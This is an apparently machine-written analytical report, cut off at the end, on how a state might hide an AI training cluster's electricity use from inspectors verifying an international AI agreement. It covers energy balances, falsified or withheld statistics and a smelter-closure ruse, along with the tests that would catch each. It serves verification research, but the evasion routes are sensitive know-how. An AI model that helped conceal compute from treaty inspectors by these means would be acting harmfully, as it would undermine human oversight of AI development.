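# Can a State Hide an AI Cluster's Electricity Use in Its National Energy Statistics?

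## How much power a large AI cluster uses and how countries count electricity

AI developers train and run their largest models in data centres, buildings that house thousands of specialised chips. A cluster is a set of these chips working together, and the biggest clusters now use as much electricity as a city. If several states agreed to restrict AI development, each would want to know that the others had not secretly kept a cluster. Electricity use could help reveal one. Chips are small and easy to move, and software can't be seen, but a cluster's electricity has to come from a power plant, which burns fuel or sits on a river, and travel along a power line. In most countries, a statistical office then adds up the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found power monitoring in five of them.

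In this report, "host state" means the country under suspicion, and "inspector" means any outside party checking on it, such as a rival government, an international body, or a group of independent researchers. Whether the host state could hide a large cluster's electricity use from the inspector depends first on how much electricity the cluster uses and how countries count electricity.

### Megawatts and terawatt-hours

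A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity used over a period. One terawatt-hour is the energy used by drawing a million megawatts for one hour. Engineers and satellite analysts describe data centres in megawatts, while statistical offices publish annual energy totals, so an inspector has to convert between the two.

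Take a cluster whose whole site draws a constant 300 MW. A year has 8,760 hours, so

300 MW × 8,760 hours = 2,628,000 megawatt-hours, or about 2.63 TWh a year.

Official tables can report the same quantity of electricity in different units. The UN's *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics (IRES)* advise countries to publish electricity in gigawatt-hours and energy balances in terajoules. In the 300 MW example, a year's use is 2,628 GWh, or about 9,460 TJ. Britain's energy balance would show it as about 226 thousand tonnes of oil equivalent.

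According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, large AI data centres use on average 60–80% of the power they could draw, because of idle time and maintenance. A site built for 300 MW would therefore use 1.6 to 2.1 TWh a year, and a site that averaged 300 MW would need a capacity of 375 to 500 MW. An inspector who estimates capacity from a photograph of cooling towers and multiplies it by the 8,760 hours in a year will overestimate how much electricity to look for.

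A 300 MW cluster is large by current standards but not extreme. The biggest site Epoch AI knows of, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. A covert project might be much smaller, like the 32 MW case in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

### From megawatts to chips

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip from the American company NVIDIA. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100e as the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format common in training. That speed is about two quadrillion operations a second, and a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100e. The draft treaty that Parshall works from counts 16-bit operations instead, so some chips score differently there. Both definitions use peak speed, but real training runs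 achieve much less. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a figure of 35–40% of peak for very large models.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, the 300 MW example would have roughly 230,000 chips. That is probably too many, because the 130 MW covers the servers but not the rest of the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but NVIDIA's standard eight-chip server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including processors, memory, fans and power supplies. For 100,000 chips, that comes to about 130 MW.

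A cluster also needs storage, network switches and other machines. Including these, Patel and Nishball estimate about 150 MW of "IT power", the power that goes to computing equipment. Cooling takes more electricity, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat that must be removed. The ratio of whole-site power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At those ratios, a 300 MW site has between 214 and 250 MW for computing, enough for about 143,000 to 167,000 H100s.

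Parshall uses a different method and gets a slightly higher number. He starts with the server's rated power, takes 80% of it because servers in practice run at about that level, and adds 60% for cooling (his range is 30–110%). This gives about 1.6 kilowatts per chip at the meter, or about 184,000 chips in the 300 MW example. Patel and Nishball's own annual figure of 1.59 TWh for 100,000 H100s implies 165,000 chips. So 140,000 to 185,000 is a reasonable estimate, and 230,000 is on the high side.

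All of this applies to a chip that is now several generations old. Newer chips do far more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* tracks a Nebraska campus where each building has an estimated IT power of 79 MW. The first building, in operation since April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e. The third, which Epoch AI estimates started up in June 2026, added about 111,000. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building will hold around 400,000 in 2028, ten times as much computing as the first with the same IT power.

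Not every campus follows this trend. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and holds about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. Its computing capacity per megawatt is well under half that of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI projects that it will fall further by early 2028. The table applies these ratios to the 300 MW example, assuming in each case that 214 to 250 MW goes to computing.

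| Hardware | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e in the 300 MW example |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 480 | 100,000–120,000 |
| Google Omaha, first building, 2024 | 510 | 110,000–130,000 |
| H100 cluster, 2024 estimate | 670 | 140,000–170,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1,240 | 270,000–310,000 |
| Google Omaha, third building, 2026 | 1,400 | 300,000–350,000 |
| Google Omaha, fifth building, projected 2028 | 5,100 | 1.1–1.3 million |

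These figures are estimates based on other estimates, because Epoch AI infers much of its data from cooling equipment and chip sales. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the largest figure in the table is more than ten times the smallest, a gap far too wide for that error to explain.

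An inspector who found 2.63 TWh of unexplained consumption could not tell how much computing it powered without some idea of whose chips the host state had. A fixed amount of computing also gets harder to find as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the computing that takes 300 MW today would need under 120 MW in two years, if the host state could get the new chips.

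### The energy balance

Countries count electricity by means of an energy balance, an account in which supply must equal use. It works because energy is conserved: whatever enters a country's wires has to leave them as consumption, exports or heat. For electricity the account runs:

generation − plants' own use + imports − exports − network losses = consumption by sector + statistical difference

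Statisticians start with generation, which is everything the power plants produce. They subtract own use, the electricity the plants need for their own pumps, lighting and cooling systems. They then add imports, subtract exports, and subtract network losses, the electricity that turns to heat in lines and transformers on the way to customers. The result should match what customers used. The standard UN layout, presented by the UN's statistics division (UNSD, 2019), splits this use into industry, transport, households, commerce and public services, and other uses. An honestly reported commercial data centre would normally fall under commerce and public services.

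The two sides never quite match, so the UN balances record the gap in a separate row, called the statistical difference. In its *Methodology notes for the energy balance*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) explains that the gap arises because the figures come from independent sources that differ in timing and coverage. A small gap is therefore normal, and DESNZ prefers it to a gap of zero, which suggests that someone has adjusted the numbers to fit. DESNZ also passes on guidance from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that statisticians should try to keep the difference below 1% for a major commodity such as electricity, investigate large gaps with the companies that reported the data, and show any gap they cannot resolve.

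A hidden cluster would widen the statistical difference in such an account, as an invented country illustrates. Suppose its plants generate 120 TWh and use 7 themselves, it imports 3 and exports 2, and it loses 8 in the network. That leaves 106 TWh for customers. Recorded sales are 105.5 TWh, so the statistical difference is 0.5 TWh, or 0.4% of supply. Now suppose the 300 MW cluster from the earlier example draws from the public grid, and the plants report their extra output truthfully, but the sales figures omit the cluster. Generation rises to 122.63 TWh while recorded sales stay the same. The statistical difference rises to 3.13 TWh, about 2.5% of supply, which a competent statistician would investigate.

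How good a check this is depends on who reports the figures. In Britain, DESNZ sends an annual inquiry to electricity companies and to the licensed suppliers that sell to customers. It covers generating capacity, fuel use, generation, sales and distribution. Major power producers also answer monthly surveys on the gas they burn, and power stations send monthly coal returns. Most customers report nothing; their supplier reports what it sold them. Firms that generate electricity for their own needs, called autogenerators, do report, however, and they do so quarterly. Sorting customers into sectors is a weak point, since DESNZ acknowledges that consistency depends on what the data suppliers can provide.

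In a country where one ministry owns the power plants, the grid and the statistical office, a single office could produce all of these figures, so a small statistical difference is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

Timing also limits the check, because countries compile the full balance only once a year. A cluster that starts up on 1 October adds only about 0.66 TWh to that calendar year, a quarter of what it will eventually use annually. The next year is the first that could show its full annual use, and the inspector sees that year's balance only after the year has ended.

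### The same cluster in six countries

The 300 MW cluster in the example would use 1% of an annual supply of 263 TWh. In a country that supplies more electricity than that, the cluster's use could fit within the gap that statisticians accept under the IEA's 1% guideline. In a country that supplies less, that gap alone could not hide the cluster for long.

The national totals below are round numbers for the mid-2020s, accurate enough to rank possible host countries but too coarse for an audit. North Korea's total is an outside estimate of its generation. The last column shows how many 300 MW clusters would together use 1% of each total.

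| Possible host | Annual electricity (TWh, rounded) | Share taken by the 300 MW example | Clusters equal to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,000 | 0.03% | 38 |
| United States | 4,000 | 0.07% | 15 |
| Russia | 1,200 | 0.2% | 4.6 |
| United Kingdom | 300 | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Kazakhstan | 120 | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| North Korea | 25 | 11% | 0.1 |

China uses as much electricity in a little over two hours as the cluster uses in a year, so a national balance is useless for finding it, even allowing for any plausible error in the rounded total. In North Korea, the cluster's annual consumption equals more than five weeks of the country's electricity, and other users would have to go without. In Kazakhstan, the cluster's 2% share is too big to pass as ordinary statistical noise, but a new mine or a cold winter could plausibly account for it. The total alone would therefore give a reason to investigate but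 would not identify the cause.

An inspector can also check figures below the national total. The same 300 MW is a larger share of one province's electricity use, a still larger share of one industry's, and most of the load at a single substation. The more detailed the host state's published figures are, the harder it is to hide the cluster in them. The inspector can also look at changes over time, since a statistical difference that rises by 2.6 TWh in one year and stays there deserves more attention than one that has fluctuated around the same level for decades.

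### Where the load can go

Because the electricity account has to balance, a host state has a limited number of ways to handle the cluster's 2.63 TWh. One is to leave the load out. If the cluster runs on public power and the state omits it only from the sales figure, the electricity appears in the statistical difference, as in the invented country. If the state also lowers reported generation to match, the plants appear to burn more fuel than their output requires. If the cluster has its own power station off the public grid, the state can leave it out of both sides of the account, but an inspector could still find the station and its fuel supply.

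The state can also record the load as something else, such as steelmaking, network losses or the power plants' own use. The national total is then correct and the energy balance still adds up, but the extra electricity shows up in whichever category it was assigned to. In the invented country, recording the cluster as network losses would raise them from 8 to 10.6 TWh, an increase of about a third with no storm or failing equipment to explain it.

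The cluster can also replace another load. If an aluminium smelter that drew 300 MW shuts down as the cluster starts, national electricity consumption may not change. The inspector then has to notice that the country is producing less aluminium.

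## Falsifying or withholding national electricity figures

A host state could run the cluster from the public grid and change its published statistics to hide the electricity use. It would have to change more than one number, because each entry in an energy balance also has to agree with a physical quantity, such as the fuel that power plants burn, the losses that a grid of that size can have, or the cement that factories make.

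### One false entry in the balance

The invented country in the earlier example generated 120 TWh before the cluster started up and 122.63 TWh afterwards. A large host country, by comparison, might generate 10,000 TWh, about as much as China.

If the small host keeps reporting 120 TWh, supply and recorded sales match, but the power plants still burn enough fuel for 122.63 TWh. If they burn coal and turn 38% of its energy into electricity, the cluster needs about 1.19 million tonnes of coal a year, at 21 gigajoules per tonne. Burning it releases about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. An inspector who divides reported generation by reported fuel would see the plants' average efficiency fall from 38% to 37.2%. That drop would be suspicious because a country's average normally changes slowly, as old plants close and new ones open. In the large host, the average would fall only to 37.99%.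 Figures for individual plants would make the gap easier to detect. A plant that produces 6 TWh but leaves the cluster's share out of its reports would appear to be 21% efficient, which is far too low for a modern coal plant.

The state can also lower the fuel figure, but it then has to change the records of mines, railways or ports. If the coal came from abroad, the exporting country has its own record of the sale. Analysts can also estimate a plant's output from satellite data without relying on the state's reports.

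If a state records the cluster's consumption as network losses, its figures for generation, fuel and emissions stay correct. But in the small host, the loss rate rises from 7.0% to 9.1% of the electricity entering the network. Losses in a power line rise with the square of the current, and the cluster adds 2.3% to the average load, so real losses should grow by less than 5%, or about 0.4 TWh. The reported increase would be about seven times that. The extra losses would be easier to hide in a country where theft already pushes losses to 20% or more, but a 300 MW customer takes its power at high voltage, where grid operators meter the lines and theft is rare.

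The state could also record the electricity under another sector. Making a tonne of cement takes roughly 100 kilowatt-hours, so 2.63 TWh would make about 26 million tonnes. If the small host makes 10 million tonnes a year and records the cluster under cement, its cement works would seem to use 363 kilowatt-hours per tonne. The extra electricity would be less conspicuous if the state spread it across all industry. It would be hardest to detect under offices, shops and public services, because they have no physical output that an inspector could compare with their electricity use.

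The table compares the effects. It assumes that both hosts burn only coal, that the large host loses 4.5% of its electricity in the network, and that industry uses 45 TWh in the small host and 6,000 TWh in the large one.

| False entry | What the inspector checks | 120 TWh host | 10,000 TWh host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation left out | Power plant efficiency, really 38% | 37.2% | 37.99% |
| Recorded as network losses | Loss rate | 7.0% → 9.1% | 4.50% → 4.53% |
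| Recorded as industrial use | Electricity per unit of output | +5.8% | +0.04% |

In the large host, the cluster doesn't change any national ratio enough to notice. The inspector would turn next to provincial figures, which can be poor. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) lists an uncertainty of ±23.8% for power-sector emissions in provinces such as Jilin and Hainan. In a province using 200 TWh a year, the cluster would add 1.3% to electricity use.

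### How wrong real figures have been

These checks assume that the other figures are right. In 2015, China raised its official coal use figures for every year back to 2000. The new figures drew on an economic census, which in principle covers every firm in industry and services. Between censuses, statisticians only sample the smaller firms. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew found in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the revision raised the energy China got from coal in 2013 by 13.6%, or about 336 million tonnes of standard coal. That is enough to power roughly 400 clusters like the one in the 300 MW example. Rappler reported that the revision raised the 2012 figure for coal use by weight from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes.

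Part of the error had been visible for years. Before the revision, China's coal supply for 2012 exceeded its reported use by 274 million tonnes, or 7.8%. Korsbakken and colleagues point out that, apart from China, only the United States and India used more coal than that in total. An inspector would have seen the gap immediately but could not have known its cause. According to the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*, the revision assigned most of the unallocated coal to industry.

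China gave no official reason for the size of the revision. The US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) suggests ordinary reasons: mismatched reporting methods, disagreements between national and provincial totals, and the difficulty of measuring a large, fast-changing market. The American environmental group NRDC cites an analysis by the research firm BloombergNEF, which traced most of the missing coal to small illegal mines. Industrial users other than power plants burned most of that coal.

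The provinces' figures did not match the national ones either. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated China's 2010 emissions twice, from the national energy balance and from the balances of 30 provinces. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide higher, about as much as Japan emits in a year. For raw coal, the gap was 747 million tonnes. China's statistics bureau blamed the factors that provinces use to convert fuels into a common energy unit. But Guan and colleagues found the gap in fuel measured in tonnes, which requires no conversion.

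Poor record-keeping at small mines and coal washeries may explain part of the gap between provincial and national energy figures. Officials may also have misreported energy use, since local governments wanted high figures to match inflated economic growth, while a national efficiency target encouraged central officials to under-report. Provincial and national figures for cement and steel agreed to within about 3%.

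A New York Times story carried by the Taipei Times (2012) describes more direct pressure. Chinese power executives said that local and provincial officials had forced plant managers to hide from Beijing how far demand had fallen. An executive with access to grid data said that electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu had dropped by more than 10% in a year. An economist with ties to the statistics bureau said that cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising use. Stocks of unburned coal at the port of Qinhuangdao had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes. The bureau denied that anyone had overstated the data.

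The executives and economists guessed that false reporting was inflating economic indicators by 1 or 2 percentage points. China generated 2,290 TWh in the first half of 2012, according to Energia.gr, so an error of that size in electricity would be 23 to 46 TWh. Local officials were allegedly exaggerating output, whereas a state with a hidden cluster would need to understate it. If the executives were right, these officials could get plant managers to file false reports, but they couldn't keep it secret, since the story appeared within weeks of the May figures it disputed.

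Electricity figures are usually more reliable than coal figures, because a fairly small number of large plants meter their output. Thermal power accounted for only 2% of the provincial coal gap that Guan and colleagues found. *Unprecedented decarbonization of China's power system in the post-COVID era* (2021) compared databases of Chinese generation and put the uncertainty at 0.7% for coal power and ±1.1% for total generation, which is still 110 TWh if the total is 10,000 TWh.

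Honest national figures can differ by more than an AI cluster uses. *Towards international E-stat for monitoring the socio-economic activities across the globe* (2012) found that the EIA put American generation in 2009 at 3,950 TWh, while the UN put it at 4,188 TWh. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the EIA subtracts power plants' own use. An inspector who compared one agency's generation figure with another's sales figure could therefore mistake the gap for the electricity use of dozens of hidden clusters.

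| Discrepancy | Size | Multiple of the 300 MW example |
|---|---|---|
| China, provincial and national raw coal, 2010 | 747 million tonnes | 630 |
| Thermal power's part of that gap | 15 million tonnes | 13 |
| China, upward revision of coal use, 2013 | 336 million tonnes of standard coal | 400 |
| China, coal supply and reported use, 2012 | 274 million tonnes | 230 |
| United States, UN and EIA generation, 2009 | 238 TWh | 90 |
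| China, 1.1% of 10,000 TWh | 110 TWh | 42 |
| China, alleged inflation, first half of 2012 | 23–46 TWh | 9–17 |

The multiples for coal show how much electricity it would have produced if power plants had burned it, though most of it was not used in power plants. They matter because the inspector needs coal data to catch a false generation figure. If a country's statistics already leave 274 million tonnes of coal unaccounted for, another 1.2 million tonnes wouldn't stand out.

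China's data on energy production and trade have been more reliable than its data on consumption. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) put the error in fuel production and trade data at under 2%, while figures for final consumption differed by more than 20%. *Making Sense of Chinese Energy Statistics* (Houser, 2013) likewise described data collection that focused more on production than on consumption and relied too much on state-owned companies' own reports. An inspector would do better to start with mines, ports and power plants than with customers.

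Growth rates are also more reliable than totals. Korsbakken and colleagues found that later revisions raised China's annual coal growth rates by 0.38 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. A sudden change is therefore easier to spot than a long-standing error. But in 2012, 0.93% of China's coal was enough for about 30 clusters.

### Tests for invented numbers

One way auditors can detect made-up figures without knowing the true ones is to check their first digits. In many sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. When economists tested the budget data reported by EU members, Greece's data deviated most from Benford's law among the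 euro countries, but Greece had already admitted that its figures were wrong.

The test works poorly on electricity data. The small host generates about 10 TWh every month, so its monthly figures nearly all begin with 9 or 1, whether they are true or not. Final digits are more useful, since each should appear about equally often. But ten years of monthly data contain only 120 figures, and a state that falsified a single year would have changed only 12 of them. Across all 120, each final digit should appear about 12 times, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so a digit that appears 18 times is still within the normal range.

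People who invent data also tend to make it too smooth. China reported economic growth of 6.7% for three quarters in a row in 2016, which drew suspicion but did not prove the figures were false. Electricity figures are easier to judge because electricity use varies with temperature, and an inspector can check weather records. Monthly figures that show no effect from a heatwave are hard to explain.

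Another sign is bunching, when too many results land exactly on a target or just on the right side of it. Chinese cities' air-quality reports in the 2000s had suspiciously many days just clean enough to count as "blue sky" days. The 2012 allegations suggest a similar pattern for electricity. A power executive quoted in The Fiscal Times' *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (2012) said officials told managers to report falling use as no change. If many did so, a chart of growth rates by plant would have a spike at zero and a gap just below it. National output for June 2012 was almost identical to a year earlier, and an analyst quoted by Energia.gr called flat growth "very rare". One flat month is not enough evidence to show bunching, and nobody seems to have published the plant-level figures needed for a proper test.

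Comparing the sum of the parts with the reported total has revealed more discrepancies than any of these methods. Examples include the gap between China's provincial figures and its national total, and the coal that had no recorded user.

Figures that omit a hidden cluster could still pass all of these tests. The cluster uses about 0.22 TWh a month. If a state leaves that amount out of otherwise genuine data, the figures still follow the weather and their final digits still look random. They don't bunch around a target, because the state has no target to hit. If the state makes the same change in every table, the sums match too. Evidence that the statistical office doesn't control, such as another country's trade records, could still reveal the omission, and so could people who know the real numbers. More people know them when the set of false tables is larger and more detailed.

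### When a state stops publishing

A state can also avoid all these checks by publishing nothing. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its oil production statistics the following year. North Korea has released hardly any regular economic statistics since the 1960s. Ukraine has restricted data about its power system since 2022 because Russia has been attacking its power plants and substations.

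When a state stops publishing electricity data, the strength of that evidence for a hidden cluster depends on how often states without one also stop. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden cluster, and that half of the states with one would stop publishing. If 20% of states without one would also stop, the chance that a state that stops has a cluster is only 22%. If only 2% of them would stop, the chance is 74%. These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why an AI agreement might require its members to publish energy data. Once publication is routine, fewer states without a cluster would stop, so stopping would be much stronger evidence of one, as well as a breach of the agreement.

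How suspicious the gap looks also depends on its timing and extent. A government that withholds nearly all its economic data during a war has an obvious motive other than hiding a cluster. Such a motive is harder to think of if a government keeps publishing national totals but drops a single province's figures soon after signing an AI agreement.

Withholding figures also leaves other records in place. After Russia withheld its oil data, analysts still estimated its exports from tanker movements and the customs records of buying countries. For electricity, neighbouring grid operators know how much they send across the border, and fuel exporters know what they sold. The inspector also has the figures published before the state stopped. These sources are most useful if the host trades a lot of energy and least useful if it burns its own coal on an isolated grid.

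### Data centres in honest accounts

Even a country with nothing to hide may not know how much electricity its data centres use. Ireland's statistics office publishes an annual figure based on meter readings, but the United States, with far more data centres, has no such count. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Its researchers use data on shipments of computing equipment, model how much electricity each device uses, and simulate the cooling. They project that data centres will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity in 2030. The gap between those two figures is about 120 times the electricity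 use of the 300 MW example, though much of it reflects uncertainty about how many data centres companies will build.

Company reports don't supply the missing figures. Maksimov (2026) explains in *Information Is Power* that an operator applying for a grid connection tells the utility the most power its data centre will ever need, but this doesn't show how much the data centre later uses. Most of the largest operators publish one electricity total for the whole company, so Amazon's total could combine its data centres with its grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity used by its AI hardware.

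The EIA has begun to collect the missing data. In March 2026, the EIA (2026) announced voluntary trial surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that run data centres. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) said it planned to follow these with a mandatory national survey. On 27 November, it proposed a new Form EIA-872, on which every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment would report its energy use annually, starting in 2027. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the EIA expects about 1,400 responses and acknowledges that no existing source measures data centres' energy use comprehensively. The EIA doesn't say in the notice whether answering would be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

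A survey like this would have a serious weakness for an inspector, because the operator of a secret cluster wouldn't fill in the form. The EIA also plans to publish only totals, to protect companies' confidential data, so outsiders couldn't check individual sites. The survey would be more useful alongside a list compiled by someone else. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a rule under which utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, must register customers that draw 50 MW or more. It also describes a bill that would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing energy survey. An inspector who had both the utilities' register and the data centres' survey answers could look for large customers that appear only in the register. A secret 300 MW cluster on the public grid should be among them. The 32 MW cluster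 in Parshall's study would be too small for the register, although it is far above the survey's 1 MW threshold.

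## Closing an aluminium smelter to free its power

In many industrial countries, a utility's register of large customers would already list some that draw 300 MW, and aluminium smelters are among the biggest. A host state could close a smelter and give its power to the cluster without changing total electricity use.

### Why a smelter is the obvious candidate

Smelters make aluminium by passing an electric current through alumina, a white powder refined from bauxite ore, which they dissolve in a bath of molten salt at about 960 °C. Each bath, called a cell or pot, runs at a little over 4 volts but takes several hundred thousand amperes. Smelters wire the cells in series to form a potline. Chemistry sets most of the electricity bill: every aluminium atom needs three electrons, or 2,980 kiloampere-hours per tonne of metal. At 4.2 volts, with 94% of the current doing useful work, a cell needs

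2,980 kAh × 4.2 V ÷ 0.94 = about 13,300 kWh, or 13.3 MWh per tonne.

Converting the grid's alternating current to direct current and running the fans and pollution controls raise the total to about 14 MWh per tonne, and most smelters need between 13 and 15. At 14 MWh, the 2.63 TWh in the 300 MW example would be enough to make about 190,000 tonnes of aluminium a year.

About 170 large modern cells would use that much power. They have to run day and night because the bath starts to freeze after a few hours without current. Restarting a frozen potline can take months. A smelter's load is therefore nearly as steady as a data centre's, and the site already has the high-voltage lines and substation to supply that load.

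The example smelter is an ordinary size. Alcoa's working plant at Massena, New York, can make 130,000 tonnes a year and has a contract for 240 MW, according to the trade magazine Light Metal Age. In China, a 163,000-tonne smelter ranks only 112th of 141, according to Inzonex's *Inner Mongolia Datang aluminium plant*. SMM's *H1 2025* puts world output at 36.5 million tonnes in the first half of 2025, and *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) puts China's share in 2024 at 59%. Together, these figures imply that China makes about 43 million tonnes a year. The example equals 0.4% of that, about 5% of Russia's output, and roughly three quarters of what Kazakhstan's only smelter can make. Britain's last smelter makes under 50,000 tonnes a year, so closing it would free only about 75 MW.

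If the Massena smelter used all its contracted power, it would consume about 16 MWh per tonne, 2 MWh above the typical figure. Part of that gap may arise because the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* leaves out the power used to cast metal and make carbon anodes, and Massena has an anode furnace (Alcoa 2025). Older cells also use more power. At a 190,000-tonne-a-year smelter, 2 MWh per tonne comes to 43 MW, more than the 32 MW cluster in Parshall's study. An inspector who compared the smelter's meter with an industry average could not tell whether the extra power went to such a cluster or to casting, anode production and older cells.

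### What each kind of cut changes in the accounts

Suppose the invented country, whose customers use about 106 TWh a year, openly closes a 190,000-tonne smelter. Electricity use should fall to about 103.4 TWh. If a hidden cluster uses the freed power, the total stays at 106 TWh, and the state has to record the cluster's 2.63 TWh under some other sector. The inspector knows how much the smelter used, and therefore how large a drop to expect. But ordinary growth of 2.5% would also offset the drop, so figures for each sector are more useful than the national total.

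The state could instead close the smelter and report that it is still running. The electricity accounts would look normal, including the 14 MWh of electricity per tonne of aluminium, because the state would have falsified the tonnage. The inspector would have to check whether the reported aluminium exists.

Operators can also free power without closing a smelter, by lowering the current or switching off some of the cells. A 760,000-tonne smelter could free about 300 MW by cutting output by a quarter. If its operator reported the lower output but the old electricity use, the smelter would appear to need 18.7 MWh per tonne, which is implausibly high. Spreading the same cut across 4 million tonnes of capacity would raise the average only to 14.7 MWh, within the range of smelters that are reported honestly. Spreading it across all of China's smelters would raise the average to 14.06 MWh, an increase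 nobody would notice.

### Missing alumina and missing metal

Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina and 0.4 tonnes of carbon anode. A smelter that makes 190,000 tonnes a year therefore receives about 1,000 tonnes of alumina a day and 80,000 tonnes of anodes a year (or the coke and pitch to make them), and ships 520 tonnes of metal a day. At the prices SMM reported for spring 2025, a year's output was worth about $480 million.

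An inspector could spot the missing alumina more easily if the smelter normally imports it by sea. A coastal smelter that does so would need about ten 35,000-tonne shiploads a year. The inspector can count the ships, and the exporting country has its own customs records. Smelters usually store only a few weeks' supply, so two or three months without a delivery would be hard to reconcile with full production. If an inland smelter gets its alumina from a domestic refinery, there is no foreign record, and the inspector would have to count railway wagons or lorries in satellite photographs.

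The missing metal should appear in trade data as lower exports or higher imports. But a state could pass off recycled aluminium as the smelter's output, since recycling takes only 5% of the energy needed to make new metal, according to the World Economic Forum. The inspector would therefore need separate figures for scrap. Even with those figures, ordinary changes in stocks could hide a shortfall of 0.4% in China.

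Industry statistics are a weak check on a false claim, because the data comes mostly from the companies themselves. The International Aluminium Institute collects voluntary company reports and publishes totals for large regions, so an outsider can't look up a single smelter. For China it relies on outside sources or estimates. It gets no energy data from producers in Iran or North Korea, and its *Primary Aluminium Production* series includes a category, "Estimated Unreported", for output that companies don't disclose.

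### Heat from the cell lines

Roughly half of a smelter's electricity ends up as chemical energy in the metal. The rest, about 150 MW in this example, escapes as heat, much of it through vents in the potroom roof. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 can measure this heat. Together they image a site every eight days, cloud permitting, at a thermal resolution of about 100 metres. A potroom can be a kilometre long but is much narrower, so the inspector would see a warm stripe but could not make out individual cells. A cold stripe would be good evidence of a closure, but changes in weather and season could hide a cut of a quarter. Fire-spotting satellites are less suitable because their pixels are at least 375 metres wide and they struggle to detect anything below about 230 °C, which is far hotter than a potroom roof.

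Traders already pay for this kind of monitoring for other metals. Earth-i's *Savant (Metals Smelting Insight)* describes a service that monitors plants with 95% of the world's copper smelting capacity and 93% of China's. It grew out of a research project, sponsored by the European Space Agency, whose stated aims included aluminium. The service was running when Chinese authorities rationed power to smelters because of a heatwave, as reported in *Global copper and nickel smelting rebounds in August, satellite data shows*. But a copper smelter has concentrated hot spots, which are easier to see than the rows of covered cells in an aluminium smelter.

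The inspector would at least know where to look, because *Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* covers 249 smelters and the 280 fossil-fuel power units that serve some of them. If the cluster moved into the old smelter, however, the site would stay warm. The cluster would give off about twice as much heat as the smelter did, but its cooling equipment would be visible in a sharp photograph.

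### A gas that marks a working smelter

Smelters also emit carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄), a greenhouse gas with few other large sources. The International Aluminium Institute's *Perfluorocarbon (PFC) Emissions* explains that it forms when a cell runs short of dissolved alumina and its voltage jumps. Fluorine from the bath then combines with carbon from the anode. Cells can also release small amounts during normal operation. The gas lasts about 50,000 years in the atmosphere, so the air always contains some. A monitoring station detects a smelter as a brief spike above this background when the wind blows from the smelter's direction.

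One such station, at Cape Grim in Tasmania, recorded the closure of a smelter almost exactly the size of the one in the example. Dunse, Derek and colleagues (2021), in *Australian and global Synthetic Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, estimated emissions from three smelters in south-eastern Australia. They used a weather model to simulate gas leaving each site, then scaled the amounts to match the station's readings. The Point Henry smelter, nearly 300 km from the station, emitted about 8 tonnes of CF₄ a year at 42 grams per tonne of aluminium, which implies an output of about 190,000 tonnes a year. After it closed in July 2014, the share of Australia's CF₄ that reached Cape Grim fell significantly.

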